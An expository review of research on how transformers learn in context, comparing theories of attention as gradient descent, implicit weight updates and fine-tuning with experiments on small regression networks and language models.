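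The guarantees are weaker for deeper networks. For two layers, Ahn and colleagues found the optimum only after requiring most of the weights to be zero and the rest to be symmetric. This optimum performs two steps of gradient descent with a separate step size for each coordinate. For more layers, they identified critical points, where the gradient of the training error vanishes. A critical point can be a minimum or a saddle, from which the error falls in some direction. One of these points corresponds to GD++, which von Oswald and colleagues had found experimentally. Ahn and colleagues trained three-layer networks that ended up with the predicted structure and an error near zero, so these critical points may well be minima.

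### A training theorem

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that training a single layer of linear attention reaches the best weights, even though the training error can have other places to get stuck. Their theorem covers gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the average error over infinitely many prompts. It assumes that the inputs and $w$ come from normal distributions with mean zero and that the labels have no noise.

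The theorem also requires that, at the start of training, the only non-zero weights are those that compare inputs with inputs and the one that copies labels into the answer slot. The layer therefore uses inputs as keys and labels as values from the start and already computes a preconditioned gradient step, so training only has to find the right preconditioning matrix.

Zhang and colleagues leave other starting points to future work. Von Oswald and colleagues' experiments began with small random weights and reached the same kind of solution, so the result probably holds more widely. But some of those runs made almost no progress for a long time before the error suddenly fell, and a theorem that starts with the right arrangement may not describe that phase. *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) replaces the infinitely small steps with ordinary ones in a related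 set-up, where the model has to output $w$ itself, but its result also requires a suitable starting point.

The theorem gives the final weights exactly, so it also shows how the layer will fail. Training fixes the factor $n/(n+d+1)$ in the weights, so a layer trained on prompts of 40 examples in 20 dimensions would on average predict only about 66% of the correct value, even if a later prompt had a million examples.

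The layer handles noisy labels, any $w$ and, in long prompts, unusual queries, but it fails when the distribution of the example inputs changes, because its weights contain the inverse of the covariance matrix from training. If we multiply all the inputs by 3, including the query, its predictions become about nine times too large. Training the linear layer on prompts with varied input distributions did not fix this. Zhang and colleagues found that large nonlinear transformers were more robust, especially after such varied training, which suggests that they don't just apply one fixed preconditioned step.

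### Relaxing the assumptions

Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) proves that softmax attention behaves like linear attention as the number of examples goes to infinity, and extends the training theorem to that limit. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) finds that, in the same limit, a softmax head gives the result of one gradient step from zero, up to a scale factor. Because both results are for very long prompts, we can infer little from them about a translation prompt with three examples.

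*Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions* (2025) studies sequences in which each state depends on earlier ones, instead of inputs drawn independently from a normal distribution. Some weights still implement preconditioned gradient descent, but on a problem with several objectives, one of which is linear regression.

The assumption that $w$ averages to zero turned out to matter more. In *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent*, Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied what happens without it. The initialisation in the title is the initial prediction for the query, the number in the empty slot, not the network's starting weights.

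If $w$ is usually close to some known value, gradient descent should start there rather than at zero. Suppose that in our two-point example $w$ averages 1.5 across tasks. One step from 1.5 gives $w = 1.55$ and a prediction of 4.65 for a query of 3, which is much closer to the least-squares prediction of 4.8 than the 2.4 we got by starting from zero. The attention layer can compute the 0.15 correction to the prediction from the errors that $w = 1.5$ makes on the examples. But it has to add this correction to an initial prediction of 4.5, and the slot contains 0 instead.

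Adding more heads can't fix this. If the example inputs were all zero, the attention layer would add nothing and predict 0 however many heads it had, whereas gradient descent from 1.5 would predict 4.5. Xie and colleagues proved that heads beyond $d+1$ don't reduce the lowest achievable error, and extra heads did not close the gap in their experiments. When they filled the slot with a trainable guess that was a linear function of the query, a single head matched gradient descent again.

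The gap should matter mainly for short prompts. If the inputs vary equally in all directions and there are enough examples, one step of the right size from zero recovers $w$, whatever its average. Xie and colleagues state a theorem that no weights minimise the error for infinitely long prompts when the average isn't zero. This is hard to reconcile with the single step, which would already have an error of zero.

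*On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) proves that a multi-layer transformer can run several steps of gradient descent from any initial $w$. So the result of Xie and colleagues rules out only a particular architecture with a zero in the slot, and leaves open whether transformers in general can start from other points.

Xie and colleagues also tested the idea on two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, by having them rate how similar two sentences were. Adding an initial guess to the prompt reduced the models' errors. In a workshop poster, Xie and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models use the guess as a prior when they learn from the prompt. However, the guess is extra information, so a model could benefit from it without doing anything like gradient descent.

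### What carries over to language models

Even without these restrictions, the theorems would be about networks trained to do regression, and there are good reasons to doubt that they explain how GPT-style models learn from prompts.

Regression and translation prompts pose different kinds of task. A regression prompt contains everything needed to find $w$ and leaves no doubt about what the question is. In the translation prompt, the word "dog" has to come from the training text, and the examples mainly show that the model should translate rather than, say, continue a list of French nouns. The difficulty there is to work out which task the user has in mind.

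Training differs too. A regression network trains only on prompts of examples, so its objective is to learn from them, whereas a language model acquires this ability as a by-product of predicting text. We therefore can't use a theorem about the best weights for the regression objective to identify the best weights for predicting text.

It is also unclear what gradient descent would mean for the translation prompt. The model would first have to represent the words as inputs and labels, and have some measure of error to reduce. The proofs assume vectors and a squared error from the start, so they leave out how a model would get from words to this setup, which may be the most interesting part of the explanation.

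Finally, a linear layer can compute only a narrow range of functions, and one gradient step on a linear model is among them, so it is not very surprising that training finds that step. A close match in deep softmax networks would be more surprising, but the evidence for one is weaker.

Researchers have published similar objections. According to Xie and colleagues, work including *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) criticises the proofs for relying on linear attention, hand-built weights and the assumption that the order of the examples doesn't matter, when it does in real models. In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) examined the evidence that researchers had offered for realistic language models and tasks, and found that untrained models, which can't learn in context, got similarity scores comparable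 to those of trained ones. A high similarity score is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned to do gradient descent.

Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesised that large language models learn in context through similar mechanisms, but they expected their findings on linear attention to explain "a limited part of a complex process".

The best defence of the proofs is that they establish feasibility, a minimal requirement for any proposed mechanism. Before this work, someone could reasonably have doubted that a forward pass could run a learning algorithm, and the construction shows that a single attention head is enough for one step. *Learning without training* (2025) similarly describes its own derivation of a gradient step as "an existence proof that the model has the capacity".

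Researchers can also derive testable predictions from the constructions, which they can't do from a general claim that models "learn from examples." If a network runs gradient descent in this way, its keys should carry inputs and its values should carry labels or their remaining errors. Those errors should shrink from layer to layer, and changing one should change the prediction by a calculable amount. In the two-point example, changing the second label's remaining error from 1.4 to 2.4 before the second layer should raise the prediction from 3.6 to 4.2.

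Researchers can run that test directly on a small regression network, where they know which positions hold the inputs and labels. To run it on a language model, they would first have to find the activations that correspond to $y_i$ in "chat → cat".

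## Treating the prompt as a change of weights

Researchers can avoid that search by setting aside inputs and labels and describing everything the prompt does as if it had changed the model's weights. This is attractive because training also changes weights, so what we know about training might apply to prompts. In *Learning without training* (2025), Benoit Dherin and colleagues at Google Research prove that such a description always exists.

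### One line of algebra

Suppose we delete the three examples from the translation prompt and keep only "chien →". Let $a_0$ be the output of an attention layer at the last position without the examples, and $a_C$ its output with them. The model next multiplies this output by $W$, the first weight matrix of the feedforward layer. If we can replace $W$ with a matrix that turns $a_0$ into $W a_C$, the rest of the feedforward layer will produce the same result as it did with the examples.

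With single numbers this is easy. If $W = 4$, $a_0 = 2$ and $a_C = 3$, the examples raise the product from 8 to 12. Leaving them out and raising the weight from 4 to 6 also gives 12. For vectors, the change of weights is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a_0)\,a_0^\top}{\lVert a_0\rVert^2}$$

where $a_0^\top$ is $a_0$ written as a row. To check it, multiply by $a_0$ and use the fact that $a_0^\top a_0 = \lVert a_0\rVert^2$:

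$$(W+\Delta W)\,a_0 = W a_0 + W(a_C-a_0) = W a_C$$

Every row of $\Delta W$ is a multiple of $a_0^\top$, so $\Delta W$ has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero change to the weights can have.

The derivation works for any $W$, $a_0$ and $a_C$, as long as $a_0$ isn't zero. Dherin and colleagues point out that the result holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights a network has before training. An untrained network given the translation prompt outputs gibberish, and some $\Delta W$ makes it output the same gibberish without the examples. Because the identity holds for both trained and untrained models, it can't by itself explain why only trained ones learn from prompts. It also holds for prompts that make a model's answers worse.

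Dherin and colleagues call the update "implicit" because it belongs to "a different computation that is never performed on the hardware". They nevertheless argue that it may help explain in-context learning, and elsewhere in the paper they call such updates the mechanism by which transformers do it. They are right that the hardware never performs the update, but the algebra doesn't support the claim that such updates are the mechanism.

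### Many updates, one output

The exact theorem concerns the smallest update. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad a_0 = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad a_C = \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad W a_C = \begin{pmatrix}5\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The formula gives the first of these two matrices, but adding the second to $W$ also turns $a_0$ into $(5, 1)$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

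Infinitely many other matrices would work too. Dherin and colleagues prove that their formula gives the only matrix with the smallest Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) among those with the required effect on $a_0$. Here its norm is 1.41, against 2 for the alternative. The network computes neither matrix, so preferring the smaller one is the researchers' choice.

The choice of update matters for other queries. If a second French word gives $a_0 = (1, -1)$, the smallest update has no effect on it, while the alternative adds $(2, 0)$ to the result. The theorem guarantees that the smallest update has no effect on any vector perpendicular to the original $a_0$. An update that reproduces the answer for "chien" may therefore do nothing for "oiseau", whereas fine-tuning a model on translation changes the weights once for all words.

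### Extension to modern transformers

The simple version leaves out the residual stream, which carries the attention output past the feedforward layer as well as into it. Dherin and colleagues correct for this by also adding $a_C - a_0$ to the bias, a constant vector at the end of the feedforward layer. This part of the "weight update" just adds the examples' contribution back to the stream directly.

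Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, correct a remaining mismatch between this version and the standard architecture. They start from a more general equation, $(W + \Delta W)f = Wg$, where $f$ and $g$ can be any two inputs to the feedforward layer. Their theorem even covers different tokens, so some update turns a block's output for the query alone into its output for an earlier token of the prompt. The existence of an update is therefore poor evidence of learning, since nobody would say that the block had learned to turn one token into another.

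Many current models have no biases, so Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) change other weights instead in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*. In Google's Gemma models, for instance, they apply rank-one updates to two matrices and adjust the scale vector of the final normalisation. Their general theorem requires that some change of weights can compensate for any change in the feedforward layer's input, and that some change can add any desired vector to its output. Llama, Falcon, Mistral and mixture-of-experts models meet both conditions. A block that ends in a normalisation without trainable scales does not, because the length of its output is bounded.

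They tested this by prompting Gemma 3 to write a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. They then removed the prompt and computed new weights for every generated token. In 32-bit arithmetic, the altered model produced the same tokens as the original. In the less precise 16-bit format, 87.5% of the tokens matched, and all of them matched after a change that made the calculation more stable. Since the equality is mathematically exact, these figures measure rounding error. So does the agreement to about one part in a million that Dherin and colleagues report for a ten-layer regression network.

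To compute the updates, Goldwaser and colleagues first run the model with the full prompt and record the output of each layer. They then choose weights that reproduce those outputs. The identity therefore can't be used to predict how the model will respond to a new prompt, because calculating the update requires running the model on that prompt first. In theory, changing the last layer alone would also be enough (in practice it caused numerical problems), so the identity doesn't show which layer the learning happens in. Goldwaser and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that their result doesn't show that a transformer executes this learning algorithm.

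### Updates that look like gradient descent

Dherin and colleagues also claim that the updates form a learning process. Adding the prompt's tokens one at a time gives a sequence of weight matrices $W_0, W_1, W_2, \ldots$, and they prove that each update is a gradient descent step on some loss.

Any sequence, even a list of share prices, can be written this way, so the result is less informative than it sounds. Suppose a weight goes from 4 to 6 and then to 5. With a step size of 1, the first step is gradient descent on the loss $-2w$, whose slope is −2, and the second is gradient descent on the loss $w$. The loss changes at every step and, because it is linear, has no minimum. Dherin and colleagues concede that the form follows algebraically from adding up updates. They consider the gradient the informative part, because it measures how much each new token changes the attention output. For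 linear attention with suitable weights, they recover the least-squares gradient step described earlier.

Their experiments are better evidence, because they could have turned out otherwise. They trained a one-layer transformer on regression prompts with two-dimensional inputs, then compared the implicit updates with real ones from fine-tuning $W$ on the same examples one at a time. The error fell in a similar way under both, and the two sets of updates pointed in similar directions. We should expect some agreement, since both updates push the same network towards the right answers. They report no such comparison for an untrained network, so we don't know how much of the similarity is due to training.

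In another experiment, they replaced attention with a recurrent network, an older design that reads tokens one by one. As the prompt grew, the changes between successive updates shrank towards zero with attention but not with the recurrent network. They take this to explain why recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning. But by their formula, the size of each change is the length of $W$ times the change in the layer's output, divided by the length of $a_0$. The experiment therefore measures how much one more example alters the output, which we could measure without mentioning weight updates. Softmax attention takes a weighted average, and averages generally change less as examples accumulate, so the changes should also shrink in an untrained attention layer.

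In their most interesting experiment, they tried to replace the updates for individual queries with a single update. They computed the exact updates for up to 100 queries with the same examples, then used least squares to find the one matrix that best reproduced their effects. As the number of queries grew, this "thought patch" also worked on queries it had not been fitted to. The algebra doesn't guarantee this generalization, though a one-layer regression network is an easy case. According to Goldwaser and colleagues, *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) uses the same approach to absorb complex prompts into reusable patches.

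In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) found that a fixed weight update did much worse than examples in the prompt. They tested Qwen2.5-0.5B on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and English-to-French translation. The model's average accuracy was 0.3% without examples and 89.3% with 16 examples in the prompt. A fixed rank-one update based on the formula of Dherin and colleagues, with no examples in the prompt, raised accuracy to only 12.8%. With this update, the model got 58.8% of capitals right but answered nothing correctly in translation or in either of the two arithmetic tasks.

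Fine-tuning a single matrix under the same rank-one restriction reached 88.2%, so the restriction was not the obstacle. Skianis and Likas tuned only the layer and the strength of the implicit update, so a more careful version might do better.

### Prompting as implicit fine-tuning

*Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) made the earlier and more ambitious claim that a GPT model given examples in effect fine-tunes itself on them.

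Their derivation starts with a linear layer trained by gradient descent. Each training input $x_i$ adds a matrix $e_i x_i^\top$ to the weights, where $e_i$ is an error signal that moves the output in the direction that reduces the error. For a new input $x$, these additions contribute $\sum_i e_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$. Linear attention computes $\sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot q)$, which has the same form. Dai and colleagues therefore read the attention to the examples as a weight update,

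$$\Delta W_{\text{ICL}} = \sum_i v_i\,k_i^\top$$

and call the values $v_i$ "meta-gradients". Unlike the update of Dherin and colleagues, this one is the same for every query. However, it requires linear attention, and the GPT models they tested use softmax.

The analogy is also incomplete, because an error signal depends on the difference between a prediction and the right answer, while a value is the token's vector multiplied by $W_V$. The rewriting still holds if $W_V$ is random, but then the "meta-gradient" is random too. Von Oswald and colleagues construct specific weights that make the values carry labels or remaining errors. Dai and colleagues needed experiments to argue that GPT does something similar.

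They took two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, and six text classification datasets. For each dataset, they put up to 32 examples in the prompt, and separately fine-tuned the model on the same examples, in one pass and in the same order. To keep the comparison close, fine-tuning changed only the matrices that produce keys and values. They then compared both versions with the original model without examples:

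- Of the test items that fine-tuning had corrected, prompting also got 86% right in the smaller model and 89% in the larger.
- The changes that prompting and fine-tuning made to the attention outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.186 and 0.225 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). For random changes it was about zero.
- When the model attended to the words of the query, its attention under prompting resembled that of the fine-tuned model (0.442 and 0.434) more than that of the original (0.338 and 0.355).
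- The two methods also ranked the tokens of the examples in a slightly similar order, with rank correlations of 0.193 and 0.214.

The first result is weak evidence because it ignores the cases where only prompting succeeded. On SST2, a set of film reviews, the smaller model classified 70.5% correctly without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with the prompt. So prompting was right and fine-tuning wrong on at least 18.8% of the reviews. Prompting was also right on 91.8% of the reviews that fine-tuning had corrected, but we would expect about that from any method with 92.7% accuracy.

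Dai and colleagues also added an average of past values to attention, modeled on momentum, a technique that speeds up gradient descent by averaging past gradients. This raised accuracy on six tasks from 51.9% to 54.7% in a model with 350 million weights. The change also increases the influence of recent tokens, which they say is known to help language models, so the improvement doesn't depend on attention being gradient descent.

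### Two re-examinations

Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison on the smaller GPT model and found a flaw in how Dai and colleagues had measured changes to the attention outputs. Dai and colleagues had scaled every output to length one before subtracting the original. Let $z$ be the original output, and let prompting and fine-tuning add two random vectors, $r$ and $r'$, that are perpendicular to $z$ and to each other and $\sqrt3$ times as long as $z$. Both new outputs are then twice as long as $z$. After scaling, the two changes are

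$$\frac{z+r}{2\lVert z\rVert}-\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}=\frac{r-z}{2\lVert z\rVert}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{r'-z}{2\lVert z\rVert}$$

Both contain $-z$, so their cosine similarity is 0.25 even though the real changes are unrelated. This is higher than either average Dai and colleagues reported. When Deutch and colleagues subtracted without scaling first, the average fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

They also corrected the comparison of attention weights, so that it measured how similarly the weights changed rather than how similar they were. Then they ran both measures on an untrained network, which can't learn in context. The results for five of the datasets were:

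| Similarity of changes | SST2 | SST5 | MR | Subj | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs, trained | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Attention outputs, untrained | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Attention weights, trained | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Attention weights, untrained | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

For the attention outputs, the untrained network matched or beat the trained one on every dataset except CB. For the attention weights, the trained model scored much higher on SST5 and somewhat higher on Subj and SST2, so the results are more mixed than Deutch and colleagues suggest when they say that untrained models score at least as well.

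Deutch and colleagues also argue, without relying on measurements, that in-context learning can't literally be fine-tuning of the whole model. Ordinary fine-tuning computes the change to a layer from the error at the end of the network, so the change depends on all later layers. But when a model reads a prompt, a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed.

Deutch and colleagues tried a version of gradient descent without this problem, which makes a prediction from each layer's output and updates each layer separately. Its average similarity to prompting was higher (0.167 instead of 0.102 for outputs and 0.336 instead of 0.267 for attention weights) but still low. This version also made larger updates, and they could not rule out that this caused the increase.

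None of this counts against the work on small regression networks, where gradient descent fits a simple function such as $w \cdot x$ and doesn't change the transformer's weights. Deutch and colleagues stress that researchers use "gradient descent" both for this and for the very different process of updating the transformer's weights.

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi compared final predictions instead of internal changes. They gave LLaMA-7B one, two, four or eight examples from four classification datasets, either in the prompt or as training data for up to 200 passes of gradient descent at several learning rates. They measured accuracy, the overlap between the ten most probable next tokens, and how similar the probabilities of the shared tokens were. As a baseline for the last two measures, they compared the prompted model's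 predictions before and after reordering the examples.

Prompting and gradient descent differed on all three measures, and the differences were larger than those between two orderings of the same prompt. Prompting was usually more accurate and improved faster with more examples. With eight examples, gradient descent reached 42% accuracy on the news dataset AGNews and 49% on SST2, and it took 512 examples to reach 69% and 75%. With a single example, some version of gradient descent matched the accuracy of prompting on each dataset, but the version varied by dataset and its probabilities still differed from those of prompting. The gaps were similar when only the value matrix of one layer was trained, to test whether prompting acts like an update to a small part of the model.

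Shen and colleagues also used the order of the examples as a test. Gradient descent on the average error ignores order, whereas a language model's answers depend on it. Deutch and colleagues reply that processing the examples one at a time, as Dai and colleagues did, makes gradient descent depend on order too. Shen and colleagues had tried such versions of gradient descent, whose outputs varied much less than those of prompting over ten orderings of eight examples. However, they first measured this after 20 passes and found that sensitivity to order fades as training continues, so the result is weaker evidence against the single pass that Dai and colleagues used.

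Experiments by Shen and colleagues make it very unlikely that prompting LLaMA-7B is equivalent to fine-tuning it on the examples. Prompting might still be equivalent to gradient descent on some unknown part of the model, since the researchers could try only a few parts.

### What would make an identity explanatory

None of these test results count against the mathematical identity that Dherin and colleagues derived, because it would hold whatever the results had been. For the implied update to explain in-context learning, it would need some property that training produced and that researchers could use to predict something new.

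The single linear layer that von Oswald and colleagues studied meets both conditions. It matches a gradient step only with particular weights. Training produced those weights, and we can use them to predict how the layer fails when its inputs grow.

In a language model, the update is the product of $W(a_C - a_0)$ and $a_0^\top$, divided by a number. Since $a_0$ comes from the query alone, all the information about the examples is in $a_C - a_0$. If this difference were nearly the same for "chien" and "oiseau" in a trained model, but not in an untrained one, it would be evidence that the model had extracted the task from the examples. Researchers could then use the difference from one word to predict the answer for another. But they would be studying a vector of activations, and describing it as a weight update would add little.

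Dherin and colleagues relate their identity to methods that edit facts in a model through rank-one weight changes, and suggest that these methods act on the same mechanism. But a rank-one change can always correct a matrix's output for a single input, so the shared form is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

Testing a prediction about new inputs can reveal a large difference between a weight edit and prompting, as some of the edits that Skianis and Likas studied show. They asked frontier models to rewrite Qwen's weights so that it would do a task without examples. In most runs, the editing model measured the shift that the examples caused in the residual stream and wrote it into the weights. The completed edits by Claude Fable 5.1 reached 88.5% accuracy, almost the same as prompting. But when Skianis and Likas reworded the query as a question and answer, the edits' accuracy fell to 13%,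 while prompting stayed at 89%. The edits had captured the effect of the examples for one format, whereas prompting evidently works across more than one.

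## Small trained models compared with known algorithms

A regression network is much easier to compare with a known algorithm than a language model is. Researchers can run least squares or gradient descent on the exact numbers in a prompt and subtract the result from the network's prediction, on as many prompts as they like. Since 2022 they have done this with softmax transformers of a dozen or so layers, which the theorems about a single linear layer don't cover. On prompts like those in training, these networks' predictions come very close to those of least squares. Researchers disagree about which algorithm the networks use, and about whether it is a known one.

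### Close to least squares

In the main task of Garg and colleagues, $w$ has 20 entries and the labels have no noise, so 20 examples determine $w$, and least squares makes no error with 20 or more. The network's squared error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40, on a scale where always predicting zero scores 1. Two cruder methods did far worse. One averages the labels of the examples nearest to the query. The other estimates $w$ as the average of $y_i x_i$, which amounts to one gradient step from zero. This network must therefore be doing more than one such step.

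Memorisation can't explain the result either. The network was trained on 32 million different vectors $w$, but picking the best of them for each prompt would give an error of about 0.2. Another network, trained on only 10,000 vectors, did about as well as the first, although picking the best of those would give an error of about 0.5.

With fewer than 20 examples, infinitely many vectors fit the data, and the least-squares solution is by convention the shortest of them. Garg and colleagues measured the $w$ the network effectively used by how its output changed with the query, and found that it pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the shortest solution.

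They also trained networks on other kinds of function. When only 3 of the 20 entries of $w$ were non-zero, the network's error after ten examples was 0.09, close to the Lasso's 0.08. On small decision trees, the network's error after 100 examples was 0.12, while XGBoost, a standard method for fitting trees, reached 0.62, or 0.31 when it received only the signs of the inputs. Comparing a network with known algorithms can only show which of them it matches best, and none of those tested on decision trees was a good match.

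### The best match changes with depth and noise

*What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) begins its explanation of how transformers arrive at such predictions with two constructions. One performs a gradient step on a single example. The other performs ridge regression by updating the inverse matrix after each example, which avoids inverting a matrix at the end. For inputs with $d$ entries, the width of the residual stream grows in proportion to $d$ in the gradient construction and to $d^2$ in the ridge construction.

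Akyürek and colleagues then trained a 16-layer transformer on eight-dimensional problems and compared its predictions with those of nearest neighbours, one gradient step on all the examples, one pass of gradient descent through the examples in order, and ridge regression with various penalties. Least squares, which is ridge regression with no penalty, matched the transformer best. Its predictions differed from the transformer's by a squared error of less than 0.01 for almost any number of examples. When the researchers added noise to the labels during training, the penalty that best matched the transformer rose with the noise, and at every noise level that penalty also gave the lowest expected error.

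The algorithm that best matched the networks also changed with depth. One-layer networks were closest to a single step of gradient descent, though not very close. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares. Akyürek and colleagues describe these changes as transitions between algorithms.

That reading depends on which algorithms were on the list. It had no gradient descent with several steps on all the examples, and a few such steps give much the same result as ridge regression. In the two-point example used earlier, where $\sum x_i y_i = 8$ and $\sum x_i^2 = 5$, two gradient steps give $w = 1.2$. Ridge regression with a penalty of $5/3$ gives the same value:

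$$\frac{8}{5 + 5/3} = 1.2$$

In several dimensions the match is only approximate, but a three-layer network that behaves like ridge regression could well be taking a few steps of gradient descent.

Small networks can't be implementing the ridge construction literally. They came close to ridge regression with a width of 16 on eight-dimensional problems and 32 on sixteen-dimensional ones, although the full matrix has 64 entries in the first case and 256 in the second. Akyürek and colleagues infer that training finds more compact methods than their construction.

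Akyürek and colleagues place these comparisons at Marr's computational level and treat the steps inside the network as a separate question. To study those steps, they trained probes on a network for four-dimensional problems. The probes could recover $\sum_i y_i x_i$ from about layer 7 and the least-squares $w$ from about layer 12, the order in which both constructions compute them. Probes recovered such quantities much less well from a control network trained with the same $w$ in every prompt, where there is nothing to learn from the examples. However, the probes worked best when they were small neural networks, whereas the constructions store both quantities in a form that a linear probe could read. Akyürek and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and they did not alter the recovered values to test whether the predictions would change accordingly.

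### Gradient descent or Newton's method

If a network improves its estimate in each layer, how fast it improves can help identify the algorithm it uses. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used this idea in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* to argue for iterative Newton's method over gradient descent. This method uses only multiplication and subtraction to approximate the matrix inverse needed for least squares.

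In one dimension, the method looks for $m = 1/S$, where $S = \sum x_i^2$, by repeatedly replacing $m$ with $2m - Sm^2$. The estimate of $w$ is then $m\sum x_i y_i$. In the two-point example, let $m$ start at 0.1, so that Newton's method and gradient descent both start from $w = 0.8$:

| Further iterations | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
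| 3 | 1.5 | 1.594 |
| 4 | 1.55 | 1.59998 |

Gradient descent halves the remaining distance to 1.6 at each step. Newton's method squares the fraction of the distance that remains, which goes from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and 1/65,536. Two, three and four iterations after 0.8, Newton's method reaches the same values that gradient descent reaches on its 4th, 8th and 16th steps, counting 0.8 as the first. We can therefore distinguish the methods by using a series of predictions from successive layers, but not from a single prediction.

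Fu and colleagues used the same architecture and task as Garg and colleagues. They froze the trained network and fitted a new output layer to each of its 12 layers, which gave one prediction per layer. For each layer, they found how many iterations of Newton's method, and how many steps of gradient descent, gave errors most similar to the layer's. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer matched about three more Newton iterations than the layer before it. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers added hundreds of steps.

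They found a second difference on inputs that vary much more in some directions than in others. Gradient descent is slow on such data because its step size has to be small enough for the directions with the most variance, so it barely moves along the rest. With a variance of 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the others, gradient descent needed 2,000 steps. A transformer trained on such data still matched 21 iterations of Newton's method, the same number as before.

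This is strong evidence that this network doesn't run one step of plain gradient descent per layer, but it doesn't show that the network uses Newton's method in particular. BFGS, which also uses information about curvature, matched the layers in the same regular way, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some second-order method. They also prove that a transformer with $k + 8$ layers can run $k$ Newton iterations. Their construction performs one iteration per layer, while each trained layer seems to advance by about three, so the trained network differs from it.

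The result also doesn't rule out every variant of gradient descent. In a footnote, Fu and colleagues mention that Vladymyrov and colleagues (2024) later found a variant that implicitly approximates the inverse and converges at the faster rate. If that variant counts as gradient descent, the disagreement is partly about terminology. The two groups also study different networks, since von Oswald and colleagues found their closest match to gradient descent in a single layer of linear attention.

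Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues write in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) that fundamental questions remain about how transformers learn and implement algorithms in context. They cite *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey with the same first author.

### Prompts unlike those in training

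Least squares, ridge regression, Newton's method and any fixed number of gradient steps from zero all multiply their predictions by 3 if we multiply all the labels by 3. We can therefore test all of them at once by making $w$ larger without changing the inputs.

Garg and colleagues ran this test in 2022. If the network's predictions scaled exactly with the labels, tripling $w$ would multiply the squared error by nine at most, from 0.0006 to 0.0054. The error instead rose to 0.0278. Tripling the inputs raised it to 0.58, while least squares would still have made no error. Garg and colleagues nevertheless called the network reasonably accurate under changed conditions, since it did well in several other tests, such as when they added noise to the labels.

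Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, found a far larger failure. They trained a 12-layer transformer on prompts with 20 examples in five dimensions and then made $w$ ten times larger. (They describe this as scaling the inputs, but the vectors $x_i$ kept their distribution and only the labels grew.) The squared error should have risen by a factor of 100, but it rose by a factor of about $10^8$. None of the algorithms compared so far can therefore exactly describe what this network computes.

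Liu and colleagues also tested whether adding layers makes a network more precise, as it should if each layer carries out further iterations. Precision improved with depth up to a point, and faster than with gradient descent, which agrees with Fu and colleagues. But networks with 32 and 64 layers had nearly the same squared error, and the networks' lowest error was about $10^{-8}$. Gradient descent reached an error almost a million times smaller, near the limit of 32-bit arithmetic.

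Liu and colleagues trace part of the problem to multiplication. They prove that one layer of softmax attention with a single head can't square a number exactly for all inputs, and an eight-layer transformer trained just to multiply pairs of numbers got its squared error no lower than about $10^{-6}$. Architectures built from multiplication and addition, including linear attention, did better when trained to imitate individual gradient steps. When they repeated those steps, their errors were 100,000 times lower than the standard transformer's and grew much less on unfamiliar problems.

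Another kind of change tests a network on directions absent from its training data. In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) trained a transformer on 20-dimensional inputs that all lay in the same 10-dimensional subspace. It did well on new prompts from that subspace but failed on prompts from the 10 perpendicular dimensions, and its error rose gradually as the query moved from the first subspace towards the second. Least squares works equally well in both. Garg and colleagues had made the opposite change, training on all 20 dimensions and testing on random 10-dimensional subspaces, and their network's error with 40 examples stayed at about 0.0006.

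Hill and colleagues tested whether the network ignores the unfamiliar dimensions and runs least squares on the rest. They projected the test inputs onto the training subspace before running least squares, and the results did not match the network's. This rules out a network that sets the unfamiliar components to zero. But training provides no information about how to weight those components, so the first layer may pass them on with more or less arbitrary weights. The network could then run a sound regression algorithm on distorted inputs and match neither version of least squares.

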